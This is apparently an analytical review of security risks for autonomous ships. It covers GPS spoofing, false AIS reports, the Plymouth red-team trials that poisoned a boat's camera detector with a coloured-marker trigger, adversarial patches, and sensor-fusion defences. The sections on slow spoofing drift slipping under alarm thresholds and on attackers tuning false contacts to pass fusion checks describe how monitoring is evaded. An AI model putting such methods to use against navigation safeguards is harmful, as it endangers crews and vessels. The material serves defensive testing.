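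Windward's figures for the start of the war are also inconsistent. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites a Windward report that more than 1,100 ships were affected on 28 February alone, but Windward's website gives that number for the first two weeks. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 affected ships from the start of the war to 3 March. These sources all support the conclusion that interference is common, but not a reliable estimate of its growth.

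Accidents are much rarer. *Navigating blind* (Yachting Monthly, 2026) reports that the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, counted two groundings and one collision due to GNSS interference in 2025, which together cost about $100 million. Windward counted 13,000 affected ships in one quarter of that year, so there was less than one accident per 4,000 affected ships. The true number of accidents may be higher, because it is hard to prove that interference caused an accident. Still, nearly all affected ships avoided one, and they had crews who could look out of the window. An autonomous ship can't be expected to avoid accidents as reliably unless its software can do what those crews did.

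### False AIS without a false GNSS position

A ship can also broadcast a false position while its own receiver works correctly. Raymaker and colleagues found 16 to 215 sanctioned ships that probably did this, depending on how strict the criteria are. One was the oil tanker Hyperion, whose AIS placed it inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route had no such problem.

The deception targets distant observers, since people nearby can see the ship. It could also mislead a nearby autonomous ship that relies on AIS, whether or not anyone intended that. The autonomous ship would place the tanker at the wrong position and have no AIS report for the tanker in front of it.

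Interference can make AIS almost useless for tracking traffic. Windward found that 393 of the 642 passages through the Strait of Hormuz logged in August 2026 never happened, according to PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning*. Software that treats every AIS report as a real ship would try to avoid many ships that are not there.

### How a false position spreads through the ship

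Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, traced which systems on a ship's bridge depend on GNSS. The electronic chart shows the ship at the position the receiver reports. The track-keeping system compares the same position with the ship's planned line and commands the autopilot to correct any difference. If the ship is on its line but the receiver reports it 500 m to the right, the system steers left until the chart shows the ship on the line, when it is actually 500 m to the left. The AIS transponder then broadcasts the false position to everyone nearby.

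Radar measures the positions of other vessels relative to the ship, so its DCPA and TCPA remain correct even if the ship's own GNSS position is wrong. Ships usually carry a spare GNSS receiver, but it picks up the same false signals, so both receivers may show the same wrong position. A gyrocompass is hardly affected because it finds north from the Earth's rotation, but satellite compasses, which are becoming more popular, rely entirely on GNSS.

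The same paper describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which grounded near Nantucket in 1995 after its GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, and the crew and the autopilot kept following the receiver's position until the ship was 31 km off course. The crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. Manufacturers later made the loss of GNSS more obvious on the bridge, but this does not help against spoofing.

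### A 500 m error and a 200 m matching limit

Sensor fusion software needs the ship's own position to compare radar with AIS. Radar might show an echo 2,000 m to the north, while AIS gives a latitude and longitude. The software adds the radar measurement to the ship's own position and checks whether an AIS report lies close enough to the result.

Suppose the limit for a match is 200 m and three other ships are nearby: a ferry 2,000 m to the north, a tanker 3,000 m to the east and a small cargo ship 1,500 m to the west. The table shows how far each ship's radar echo appears from its AIS-reported position, ignoring ordinary measurement errors.

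| Situation | Ferry | Tanker | Cargo ship | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions true | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 3 |
| Tanker's AIS 500 m too far east | 0 m | 500 m west | 0 m | 2 |
| Own position 500 m too far east | 500 m east | 500 m east | 500 m east | 0 |
| Own ship, ferry and tanker all at the same false point, 500 m east of own ship | 2,000 m north | 3,000 m east | 500 m east | 0 |
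| All four positions 500 m too far east | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 3 |

A false AIS report breaks the match between one ship's radar echo and its AIS position, but a false own position breaks the match for all three ships. The software may then show six objects instead of three: three echoes without a name and three AIS ships without an echo. The cause is easy to identify, however, because the errors are equal in size and direction. If random errors are about 100 m per ship, the average over nine ships is accurate to about 33 m, so a common shift of 500 m stands out.

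This check becomes less reliable when the other ships receive the false signals too. In the fourth row, the three mismatches have nothing in common, and the one ship with a true position looks like another ship with false AIS. AIS still provides a clue, because it now places the ferry and the tanker exactly at the position given by the ship's own satellite receiver. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) shows a similar case from June 2025, when the AIS positions of a dozen ships circled over a single Iranian refinery.

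In the last row, the comparison does not reveal the error. The ships could still avoid one another, because their relative positions are correct, but each would be 500 m from its plotted position. A ship can detect this error only by checking its position against something without a GNSS receiver, such as the coastline, a charted buoy or the seabed.

A looser matching limit would hide the error rather than correct it. NavEYE's published constants set a very loose limit and favour AIS almost completely. With these constants, a 500 m error in the ship's own position would not break any matches, and the combined track would misplace another vessel relative to the ship by almost 500 m. A vessel on a collision course could then appear to pass at a safe distance.

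A test of the fusion software should therefore include all five situations and check whether the software blames the right source for each error.

### The yacht trial of 2013

The first controlled test of spoofing on a ship took place in 2013 aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65 m yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. In international waters about 30 miles off Italy, an invited team from the University of Texas at Austin, led by Todd Humphreys, used false GPS signals to take control of the yacht's course.

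The bridge equipment raised no alarm, according to UT Austin. WeLiveSecurity (2013) reported that the yacht would have appeared from the controls to be travelling in a straight line, while its wake showed that it was turning. The autopilot was working properly but correcting an error that did not exist.

The trial shows that this can happen on a real ship with standard equipment. Because it involved only one yacht with a cooperative crew, it cannot show how often such an attack would succeed or how soon an unsuspecting crew would notice. It is still more relevant to autonomous ships than the MSC Antonia case, because the false position acted directly on the steering, and the researchers knew the true position.

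### Why a slowly growing error is hard to detect

In their later analysis, Bhatti and Humphreys examined how well a ship can detect spoofing with only its compass, its speed log (which measures speed through the water) and a model of its motion. A Kalman filter predicts the ship's position from these and compares it with the GNSS position. The alarm depends on

$$q = \nu^{T} S^{-1} \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the difference between the two positions and $S$ describes how large that difference normally gets. The ship raises an alarm when $q$ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to allow one false alarm a month.

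Currents also push a ship away from its predicted position. In the researchers' main example, the ship is in danger once it is 3 km off its track, and the best interval between checks is about 100 minutes. With their figures for currents, the prediction is typically off by about 300 m in each direction by then. To avoid frequent false alarms, the threshold has to be set so that an alarm is raised only when the measured position differs from the prediction by about 1,060 m or more.

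A position error that grows by 0.1 m/s (0.2 knots) adds only 600 m between checks. After each check without an alarm, the filter uses the false position as its new starting point, so the next check also measures only 600 m of error. The error takes more than eight hours to reach 3 km, and each of the about five checks in that time has less than a one in ten chance of raising the alarm. An error that grows by 1 m/s would be obvious at a check, but it reaches 3 km in 50 minutes, and half the time no check takes place before then.

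In both cases, the ship gets 3 km off its track without an alarm about two-thirds of the time. More frequent checks would help with the fast error but make the slow one even harder to detect. The result depends strongly on how far off its track the ship can safely be:

| Distance off track at which the ship is in danger | Chance of reaching it without an alarm, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 400 m or less | over 90% |
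| 3 km | about 67% |
| 7 km or more | close to zero |

Dead reckoning therefore works well as a check in the open ocean but poorly near the coast, where an error of a few hundred metres matters. The first check would have detected jumps like those in the MSC Antonia's AIS track.

These probabilities assume that an attack is under way at the speed least favourable for the ship, so they are not forecasts for an ordinary voyage. They may still be too optimistic, because the model assumes that currents change randomly within a few minutes and so partly cancel out. A steady, unknown current of 0.2 m/s would carry the ship 1,200 m in 100 minutes, four times the typical error in the model, and the threshold would have to rise to prevent false alarms.

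Bhatti and Humphreys write that security improves significantly if the crew also compares radar echoes with the coastline, buoys and other ships' AIS. But the coastline on radar often fits the chart poorly even on a normal day, because of tides, coarse charts and measurement errors, so many crews don't trust the comparison. Software that learns the usual size of these errors on a given route could probably make better use of the comparison.

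### Tests of receivers and navigation software

Engineers can test a receiver in the laboratory without broadcasting false signals by connecting it to a signal simulator with a cable. Because they know the true position, they can measure the receiver's error and how long it takes to raise an alarm and to recover after the interference stops. They can also record real radio signals during an incident and replay them to several receivers. This lets them compare the receivers fairly under realistic conditions, but a recording covers only one place and one kind of interference.

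Tests at sea add the ship's motion and reflections from the ship and the sea surface. Sail-World reported that a year after the yacht trial, Mark Psiaki and Brady O'Hanlon of Cornell University spent a week on the same yacht testing a spoofing detector against Humphreys' equipment.

Developers can replay recorded positions into the navigation software to test how the rest of the ship responds to a false position, which a receiver test does not show. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a good candidate for replay, the disturbance off Los Angeles on 29 January 2026. The AIS positions of at least seven ships jumped within an hour, and the US Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. A container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and a tanker's rose to just over 30. At least one ship's AIS stopped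 for nearly an hour.

The 60-knot limit that Raymaker and colleagues use would detect the container ship's false speed but not the tanker's. A limit suited to each type of ship would detect both. The software also has to keep tracking the silent ship by radar, without treating the missing AIS as proof that the ship has gone.

Heading can provide another check. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared on AIS to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, but the tracking service MarineTraffic noticed that the tracks did not match the ships' reported headings. This check works for ships with a gyrocompass, but less reliably for those with a satellite compass.

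Unplugging the GNSS antenna does not adequately test a ship's response to spoofing. It simulates a loss of signal, which most equipment recognises, and it may not reveal hidden dependencies on GNSS. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* notes that GPS also sets ships' clocks and regulates radar equipment. The March 2026 report likewise mentions disruption to radar in the Gulf. If radar is a ship's fallback, testers should therefore check it while the GNSS data are false.

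### Finding the ship's position without satellites

In October 2026, the British company Voyant demonstrated radar positioning on an uncrewed boat, the Kraken K3 Scout, in the Solent on England's south coast. The software compared live radar images with stored maps using a particle filter, according to MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* (2026).

A particle filter starts with many possible positions for the ship, called particles. It moves each one according to the ship's speed and heading, then checks how well the radar image fits the map from that position. It discards most of the positions that fit badly, copies those that fit well, and repeats this with the next image. After a while, the particles usually gather around the true position. If two stretches of coast look alike, the particles may split into two groups, which at least shows that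 the position is uncertain.

The trial shows that the method can run on an autonomous vessel at sea. Voyant compared its estimate with GNSS, but the published account gives no error in metres, so it does not show whether the system would notice a 500 m offset. The Solent also has land on both sides, and the method would be much less useful offshore, where radar may detect nothing that is on the map, though an error of a few hundred metres is also less dangerous there. A more informative trial would report the error on the worst few per cent of measurements, at different distances from land and in heavy rain.

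Other systems use different radio signals. Kassas reports that his laboratory navigated a vessel off Greenland with signals from communication satellites in low orbit. These satellites are much closer than GPS satellites and their signals are stronger, so the signals are harder to jam. In an earlier test with Starlink signals, his team determined position to within metres, but he gives no accuracy figure for the vessel.

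The survey company Fugro has taken a simpler approach and fitted several ships with antennas and software that filter out jamming. In Lhomedet and Terroy's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit*, the company's chief executive says this "makes a difference already", but the article includes no measurements.

On 20 October 2026, the Japanese classification society ClassNK revised its Guidelines for Advanced Safety Measures to cover ships with systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew, according to PortNews. In the same month, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise finding their position by radar, by eye, from the stars and by dead reckoning.

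Both measures rely on someone on board to respond. On a ship without a crew, the software has to stop using the false position for steering, mark the ship's own AIS reports as unreliable and switch to another source of position. If no other source is accurate enough for the waters ahead, the software has to slow or stop the ship while there is still room.

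## Attacks on a ship's detectors: the University of Plymouth sea trials

An attacker can also target the software that detects other vessels instead of the satellite signals. Researchers at the University of Plymouth have tested such attacks on Bauza, an uncrewed boat that the university and the Royal Navy use for experiments. In 2023 they reported which attacks worked on its camera software, based partly on trials at sea. In 2025 they published a defence that checks the camera, radar and AIS against one another.

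Besides false AIS and radar signals, the Plymouth researchers tested three kinds of attack on the detector itself. Poisoning alters the training data so that the finished model contains a hidden fault. A perturbation changes pixel values in the image the detector receives, often by too little for a person to notice. A patch is a conspicuous, printable pattern that covers only a small part of the scene.

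### Red-teaming a boat with one camera

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, introduced RedAI, a checklist for testers who attack a system with its owner's permission. The testers first agree the scope and limits with the owner. They then gather information about the system, work out the likely threats and try the attacks. They rank each attack by how easy it is, what an attacker would gain and how much harm it would do, and report it with suggested defences. They test again after the owner has made changes, and from time to time as new attacks appear.

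The team applied the checklist to software that takes over Bauza when the link to its remote operator fails. This software relies on one forward-facing camera and a YOLOv8 detector. The boat continues its mission unless the detector finds an object, in which case it stops and waits for the link to return. If the detector misses a vessel, the boat therefore keeps going. The software had no defences against adversarial attacks and no second sensor to check the camera.

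A manipulated detector could have steered Bauza into something in a busy port, so for the riskier tests the team put the same detector on a much smaller boat, Yellow Tin, and controlled the throttle manually.

Poisoning was among the most effective attacks. The team altered the training data so that the detector would misidentify any vessel with a particular coloured marker. The detector worked normally until the marker came into view, then failed to recognise the vessel, and the autonomous boat ran into it. An ordinary acceptance test would not have revealed the fault, because its images would not contain the marker.

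Conditions at sea changed the strength of this attack in ways that a laboratory test would not have shown. The attack's strength also depended on the position of the sun and the size and brightness of the marker. Salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened the attack, but they do not make the ship safer because they also weakened normal detection.

Perturbations looked much less practical at sea than on a computer. On a stored picture, the team lowered the detector's confidence in a boat from 0.82 to below 0.3, the minimum for a detection. Earlier researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, but this was less effective on Bauza's high-resolution pictures, and changing 50 pixels had limited success. A real attacker would also have to alter the video in real time inside the boat's computer, and someone with that access could take control of the boat in simpler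 ways.

Walter and colleagues considered patches one of the most likely attacks, because the attacker only has to place a pattern within the camera's view. But their example is weak evidence, because they added the patch to a picture digitally, and it hid a vessel that the detector had found with a confidence of only 0.57, in rain and difficult light. The physical evidence from the sea trials concerns the poisoned detector and its marker.

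The Plymouth researchers did not report the number of runs, success rate or distance for the sea tests, so the results show that such an attack can work on a real boat but not how often. They also built a filter to find poisoned pictures in a training set. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. If half the test pictures were poisoned, the filter also flagged about one clean picture in ten. In a training set with one poisoned picture in a hundred, only about 7% of the flagged pictures would then be poisoned, and people would have to check every flagged picture.

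### Three detectors and three checks

The 2023 tests suggested that a boat should not rely on its camera alone. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) built a defence on this idea, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR). They recorded Bauza's camera, radar and AIS displays off Plymouth on several days between 2022 and 2024, and trained three small YOLOv8 detectors, one for each kind of picture.

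The radar and AIS detectors thus work on screen images. This is unusual for AIS, which arrives as digital messages that already contain each ship's position and often its length. Software that decodes the messages directly does not need to recognise symbols on a chart, so an attacker could not fool it by changing pixels.

Each detector gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for every contact it finds. The defence then applies three checks:

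1. The multi-sensor check looks for the same object in the other sensors' data. An AIS report of a ship within radar range should have a radar echo.
2. The position check tests whether the matching contacts are in the same place. A 3 × 3 matrix, called a homography, converts a position on the radar display into a point in the camera picture. Because the conversion is inexact, the software allows for a spread of likely positions around that point.
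3. The metadata check compares the length and width in the AIS report with the size of the radar echo. A classifier decides whether the pair is plausible. A buoy under a false AIS report of an oil tanker should fail.

The last two checks have physical limits. A homography is correct for only one camera angle, but a small boat pitches and rolls, which moves the horizon in the picture. Radar echo size is also a coarse measure, since a one-degree beam is already about 32 m wide at one nautical mile.

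Each check adds a fixed amount to the confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. With $C_0$ the detector's confidence, the final score is

$$C = \min\left(\max\left(C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta_k s_k,\; 0\right),\; 1\right),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the amount for check $k$, and $s_k$ is $+1$ for a pass and $-1$ for a failure. The outer functions keep the score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the amounts. Walter and colleagues give 0.3 as an example but do not publish the values they used in the experiments.

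Support from two other sensors can turn a mediocre camera detection into a certain one. Suppose the camera detects a cargo ship with a confidence of 0.6, and all three amounts are 0.3. Radar and AIS both show a ship, so the score rises to 0.9. The positions agree, which would raise it to 1.2, but the score is capped at 1. The AIS length also fits the radar echo, but the score is already at its maximum.

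The defence does not delete contacts with low scores. It shows the score to a remote operator, who can then look more closely.

### Results of the four experiments

Walter and colleagues also held demonstrations at sea, but their published figures come from recorded scenes. They measure loss as the squared difference between the confidence and the true value (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one), averaged over the contacts. For example, a false contact with a confidence of 0.7 has a loss of 0.49. In the last two columns below, high values are good for real contacts and low values are good for false ones.

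| Test | Scenes | Loss without defence | Loss with defence | Reduction | Mean confidence without defence | Mean confidence with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real contacts, no attack | 300 | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| False contacts from perturbations | 100 | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| False contacts from patches | Not stated | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
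| One false AIS or radar contact | 100 | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Three false contacts | 100 | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five false contacts | 100 | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figures are reductions of up to 35% for perturbations and up to 100% for patches and false signals. The 100% for false signals applies only to a single false contact. The loss falls by 20% with three false contacts and by 29% with five, and these contacts still have a mean confidence well over 0.6.

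The defence gets much worse as the number of false contacts rises from one to three, then improves from three to five. Walter and colleagues write that it improves with more false contacts because it has more information, but this does not account for the initial decline. A likely reason for the decline is that false contacts can confirm one another. The defence rejects a lone false AIS report because it has no matching radar echo, but when several false AIS reports and radar contacts appear together, some may lie close enough to pass as a pair.

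In the test without an attack, the defence raised the average confidence in real contacts but also made the scores vary more. The published spread implies that at least one real contact ended with a confidence of 0.23 or less. The detectors were set to report objects at 0.3 or higher, so the defence probably pushed this contact below the limit. The researchers do not identify the contact.

For the perturbation test, the team altered the pictures so that the AIS and radar detectors would report objects that did not exist. One defence cut the loss by 35%, but the false contacts still had a mean confidence of 0.54. JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and removes fine detail, worked better, cutting the loss by 61% and the mean confidence to 0.33. Adding random noise to the pictures made almost no difference.

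Walter and colleagues object that JPEG compression helps only against perturbations, that some attacks survive it, and that it could erase distant boats from the image. The last objection is serious because a small boat at sea may be only a few pixels wide, but they did not measure the effect. They suggest using both defences together. In any case, the 35% figure is for an attack that the group had judged unlikely at sea two years earlier.

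The patch test attacked only the camera detector, and the patches again created false objects. The defence reduced every score to zero because neither radar nor AIS supported the camera's detections. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, did far less. Retraining the detector with 197 extra patched examples, about a tenth of its training data, lowered the mean confidence in the false objects only from 0.50 to 0.43 and made the detector slightly less accurate on normal pictures.

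They give no sample size for the patch test. Their p-value is what the usual approximation gives for 98 pairs of scores if the defence lowered the score in every pair, so the test was probably about as large as the others.

The defence increased the average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds. A ship at 15 knots covers about 2 m in 0.28 seconds, so the delay is small if the ship has a similar computer. The experiments did not test how the ship would respond, for instance how often a false contact would make it stop or turn.

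### A real kayak that only the camera can see

Suppose the camera detects a kayak with a confidence of 0.7. The kayak has no AIS, and its radar echo is so weak that the radar detector usually misses it. The table uses the same adjustments of 0.3 and limits the score after each check.

| Step | Cargo ship on all sensors | Kayak on camera only | Kayak on camera and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera confidence | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
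| After multi-sensor check | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| After position check | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| After metadata check | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

In the middle column, the kayak has no matching radar or AIS contact, so it fails the first check. The software also has no second position or AIS length to compare, and if it treats missing data as a failure, the score drops to zero. If the radar detects the kayak's echo, the score stays at 0.7. If the echo comes and goes, the score could jump between 0 and 0.7 from one sweep to the next, which would make the kayak difficult to track.

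The value in the last column depends on when the score is capped at 1, and the published descriptions differ on this. The step-by-step algorithm caps the score after each check and gives 0.7, while the formula above caps it once at the end and gives 1.

Subtracting less for each failed check does not solve the problem. At 0.1 per check, the kayak would keep a score of 0.4, but so would a false object that started at 0.7. Half of the single false contacts started with a confidence of about 0.74 or more, and all of them ended at zero, so the three amounts the team subtracted must add up to at least 0.74. A real kayak that started at 0.7 and failed all three checks would therefore also have ended at zero.

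Walter and colleagues write that the software looks for a second contact "when appropriate", and they describe the rejected patches as objects large enough for radar to detect. Their software may therefore skip the check for small craft. However, the published formula has no neutral value for a skipped check, and an exemption would have a drawback, because it would also apply to a patch that the detector classifies as a kayak. None of the experiments separately tests a real small craft without AIS or a strong radar echo, so they don't show how the software would treat one.

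A better rule would account for how likely each sensor is to detect a given type of object. Suppose radar detects 95% of steel ships at a given distance but only 20% of kayaks, and the camera reports an object that has a 70% chance of being real. If radar shows nothing, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 10% for a steel ship, because a real one would almost certainly have produced an echo. For a kayak, it falls only to 65%. The autonomous ship could then slow down for the possible kayak and ignore the supposed steel ship. To use this rule, developers would need measured detection rates by vessel type, distance and sea state.

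The same weakness could matter when an attack hides a real boat, which can lead directly to a collision. If a patch hides a boat without AIS from the camera, the system may also lose confidence in the boat's radar contact because nothing else confirms it. Walter and colleagues expect their approach to help against such attacks, but all three of their attack experiments measure false objects, which can cause needless stops and turns.

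An operator on the link can respond to a low score by checking the camera picture, and may well recognise the kayak. If software alone uses the score to choose a course, a score of zero could cause it to ignore the kayak. The defence would then need a separate category for objects that one sensor has detected and the others could easily have missed.

### What the attacker knew

In the patch test, the simulated attacker had full access to the camera detector. In the perturbation test, the attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores but not their internal workings. The researchers designed both attacks to raise the detectors' own confidence, without accounting for the three checks or the final DFCR score. In the last experiment, they added false signals but do not report tuning them to pass the checks.

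The results therefore describe attackers who did not know about the defence or ignored it. An informed attacker would try to create contacts that pass the checks, and the losses could be much higher.

In an earlier test with RedAI, Walter and colleagues fooled a simpler fusion system with a coordinated attack. They sent false AIS messages that matched the position of a small object, such as a buoy, which radar and camera had both detected. The metadata check is meant to stop this, but the published results include no separate figure for it. Walter and colleagues argue that an attacker would need an object as large as the ship in the false report, which would be difficult and of little use. This argument is less convincing for a small boat than for an oil tanker, because a small boat's echo can resemble a buoy's.

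A stronger test would aim the attack at the final score and include real kayaks and small boats in the same scenes. It would report how many false contacts stay above the score at which the ship acts and how many real craft fall below it. Both numbers are needed because a developer can always improve one by making the other worse.

### Other evidence from near the waterline

The most recent study with a similar camera view is *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026). Its situation is the opposite one, in which a camera on shore is used to detect hostile uncrewed boats, but the camera views hulls from the side and close to the water, much as a ship's camera does. Reifschneider digitally added patches to the hulls and counted how many boats disappeared from the detector's output.

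When the attacker knew the exact detector, the patches hid 18% of the boats from a small YOLO model and 23% from a large one. Patches made for a related model hid 18–29%, but those made for a different type of detector hid only 5–8%. An attacker who does not know which detector a ship uses may therefore be much less successful. Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 pictures. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure (6 of 33 boats) is about 9% to 34%. Severe glare or spray raised the share of hidden boats by up to 22 percentage points.

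None of 420 attempts made the detector label a hostile boat as a harmless one. Reifschneider contrasts this with an earlier study of cars, where a patch changed the label in over 90% of trials. The 420 attempts reused a few dozen pictures and one type of patch, so they do not rule out such an attack on boats.

The boats in these pictures were fairly large, at least 32 pixels along the shorter side of the bounding box. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples, a boat 2 m high reaches that size only at about 100 m, or about 13 seconds away at 15 knots. A zoom lens would produce the same picture from farther away. At one nautical mile, a patch on a 6 m boat would shrink to a pixel or two in the wide-angle view and could hardly show a pattern. Hull patches are therefore probably a short-range problem for a typical ship's camera, and the detector is likely to miss a distant boat even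 without a patch.

Reifschneider relies on radar to detect the hidden boats. If radar tracks an object that the camera misses, the system raises an alarm. The Plymouth defence may lower its confidence in the same situation. For a ship, the alarm is the safer response at short range. At longer range it would sound constantly, because radar detects ships far beyond the camera's range, and sea clutter would add more alarms. The study assumes this check works and did not test it with real radar.

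There is also some evidence that poisoning works with ordinary maritime pictures. Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, poisoned the training data of a YOLOv5 detector, using shore and shipboard pictures from the Singapore Maritime Dataset. They made small changes to the pictures and left the labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. They report a considerable drop in accuracy, mainly for small and mid-sized vessels. An attacker would need access to the training data, which a developer can protect with access controls and a record of every file's checksum. Neither measure helps if the pictures were already poisoned when the developer obtained them.

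Adversarial training looks more promising in another study than it did at Plymouth. In *RAFS-Net*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a ship surveillance system on attacked pictures and reported a 9.1% gain in mean average precision on a set of such pictures. Their abstract gives neither the starting score nor the viewpoint of the cameras. The gain also may not extend to attacks unlike those in the training data.

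### Attacks on pictures taken from above

Patches have had their largest effects on ship detectors in overhead images. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) digitally added patches to the ships in HRSC2016, a set of 1,061 high-resolution overhead images with 2,976 ships. They tested three sizes of YOLOv5.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the attack lowered average precision from 99.0 to between 30.9 and 38.5. Patches of random noise lowered it only to between 88.3 and 92.7, so most of the drop came from the patch's pattern and not from covering part of the ship. The Plymouth patch test lacked this important control. Liu and colleagues give two different sets of clean scores for the same detectors, 94.8 to 96.9 in one place and 99.0 in another, but the drop is far larger than this discrepancy.

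The patches remained fairly effective against detectors the team had not designed them for. One patch succeeded on 54.1% of ships against the detector it was designed for, and on 38.3% and 49.9% against the other two. But all three detectors belong to the same YOLOv5 family. Reifschneider's much lower rates for a different type of detector are probably a better estimate of how often an attack would succeed if the attacker didn't know which detector the ship used.

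These scores provide little evidence about attacks on a ship's own camera. From above, the whole deck is visible, a flat patch on it always faces the camera, and the ship's size in the picture changes little. A camera on another ship sees the side of the hull at a changing angle, and the hull may grow from a few pixels to hundreds during the approach. Waves and spray can cover the patch, and the sun can wash out its colours. The patch has to work under these conditions for long enough to affect the tracking software. None of these studies photographed the same patch on a real hull from both viewpoints, so the size of the difference is unknown.

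In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust also used overhead pictures, taken by satellite, to study attack monitoring, in which a second program looks for signs that someone has altered a picture. They ran segmentation software on a small computer of the kind a drone might carry and made 10,000 altered pictures for each attack.

The researchers compared three kinds of evidence that a picture had been altered. Measurements of the picture, such as its texture and fine detail, separated altered from clean pictures almost perfectly. Internal statistics from the ship-finding software worked well for some attacks and poorly for others. Readings of the computer's temperature, power use and workload were no better than guessing, perhaps because other programs running at the same time masked any signal.

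The near-perfect result is less useful at sea than it looks. Bouhlal and Brust trained a separate monitor for each attack and tested it on that attack with the same settings, so they did not measure how well it would recognise an unfamiliar one. Some of what they counted as attacks was simple blur or random noise. A monitor that reacts to blur may raise an alarm whenever spray reaches the lens, but on a ship it would have to tell an attack from bad weather.

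For one of the attacks, the monitor wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean satellite pictures. At one picture per second, that is about 17 false alarms an hour, not counting any that fog or salt on the lens might cause.

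## Full-scale trials: Japan's MEGURI2040 ships and the hours needed to prove safety

In Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, cargo ships and ferries up to 222 m long have sailed ordinary shipping routes under automatic control, whereas the Plymouth researchers worked with small boats and recorded scenes. The Nippon Foundation, a grant-making charity, launched the programme in February 2020 to ease a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents caused by human error. It wants half of Japan's coastal shipping to navigate autonomously by 2040.

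### Six trial ships, then four in service

In the first stage, six vessels made demonstration voyages between January and March 2022. Suzaku, a 95 m container ship, probably had the hardest test, sailing 790 km from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back. According to the Nippon Foundation's *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed* (2022), about 500 ships pass through Tokyo Bay each day. A centre on shore monitored the voyage and could take control remotely.

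Suzaku made 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the 20-hour outbound leg. The automatic system was active for 97.4% of that leg and 99.7% of the return. The crew took over a few times, for a total of about half an hour on the way out and a few minutes on the way back.

The second stage put four ships into regular service. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) gives their routes and inspection dates.

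| Ship | Type and length | Route | Passed inspection | Cameras connected to the automatic system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 65 m | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima island | December 2025 | None |
| Genbu | Container ship, 135 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with four stops | January 2026 | All round |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Ship for trucks and trailers, 174 m | Kushiro to Hitachi | February 2026 | All round |
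| Mikage | Container ship, 97 m | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 | 180 degrees |

The Nippon Foundation calls the ships equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, meaning the system needs no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. Its *Update on MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program’s Progress to International Maritime Organization* (June 2026) described the next step as collecting navigational data, partly for use when the IMO's rules become binding. Japan's transport ministry aims for full-scale commercial operation by around 2030.

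### What the crew still do

The last column of the table comes from *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison that the ministry (MLIT) drew up before Genbu was finished. All four ships use radar and AIS, but the ferry uses a human lookout in place of a camera. On every ship, people identify the lights of other vessels and the shapes that vessels hoist by day to show, for example, that they are fishing. People also listen for sound signals and radio calls, including distress calls.

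The automatic system therefore does only part of the look-out that Rule 5 requires, and the missing part can change which ship has to give way. For example, a detector may label a trawler "ship", but only the trawler's lights or shapes show that it is fishing and that most other vessels have to keep clear of it.

On Mikage and the car ferry Sunflower Shiretoko in 2022, a person had to approve each avoidance route, and the time this took sometimes made the ship turn too early or too late. To steer manually, the crew had to walk over to the ordinary controls, which was awkward in a hurry.

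Hokuren Maru No. 2 made three test voyages of three days each in October 2023, with the crew keeping up their normal navigation duties throughout. The system operated for about 96% of the time in its designated areas, according to The Maritime Executive's *K Line Car Carrier Completes Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Voyages*. If the ship had spent all nine days in those areas, the remaining 4% would come to almost nine hours.

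An operating rate measures how long the system was switched on, and a system can stay on while failing to detect a boat. The rate also excludes time outside the operating limits, so a developer could raise it by narrowing those limits.

### What is known about detection

The programme's announcements give distances, durations and operating rates, but no counts of undetected boats or false alarms. They also do not separate night from day, although the long voyages ran through the night. The developers' technical reports contain more detail.

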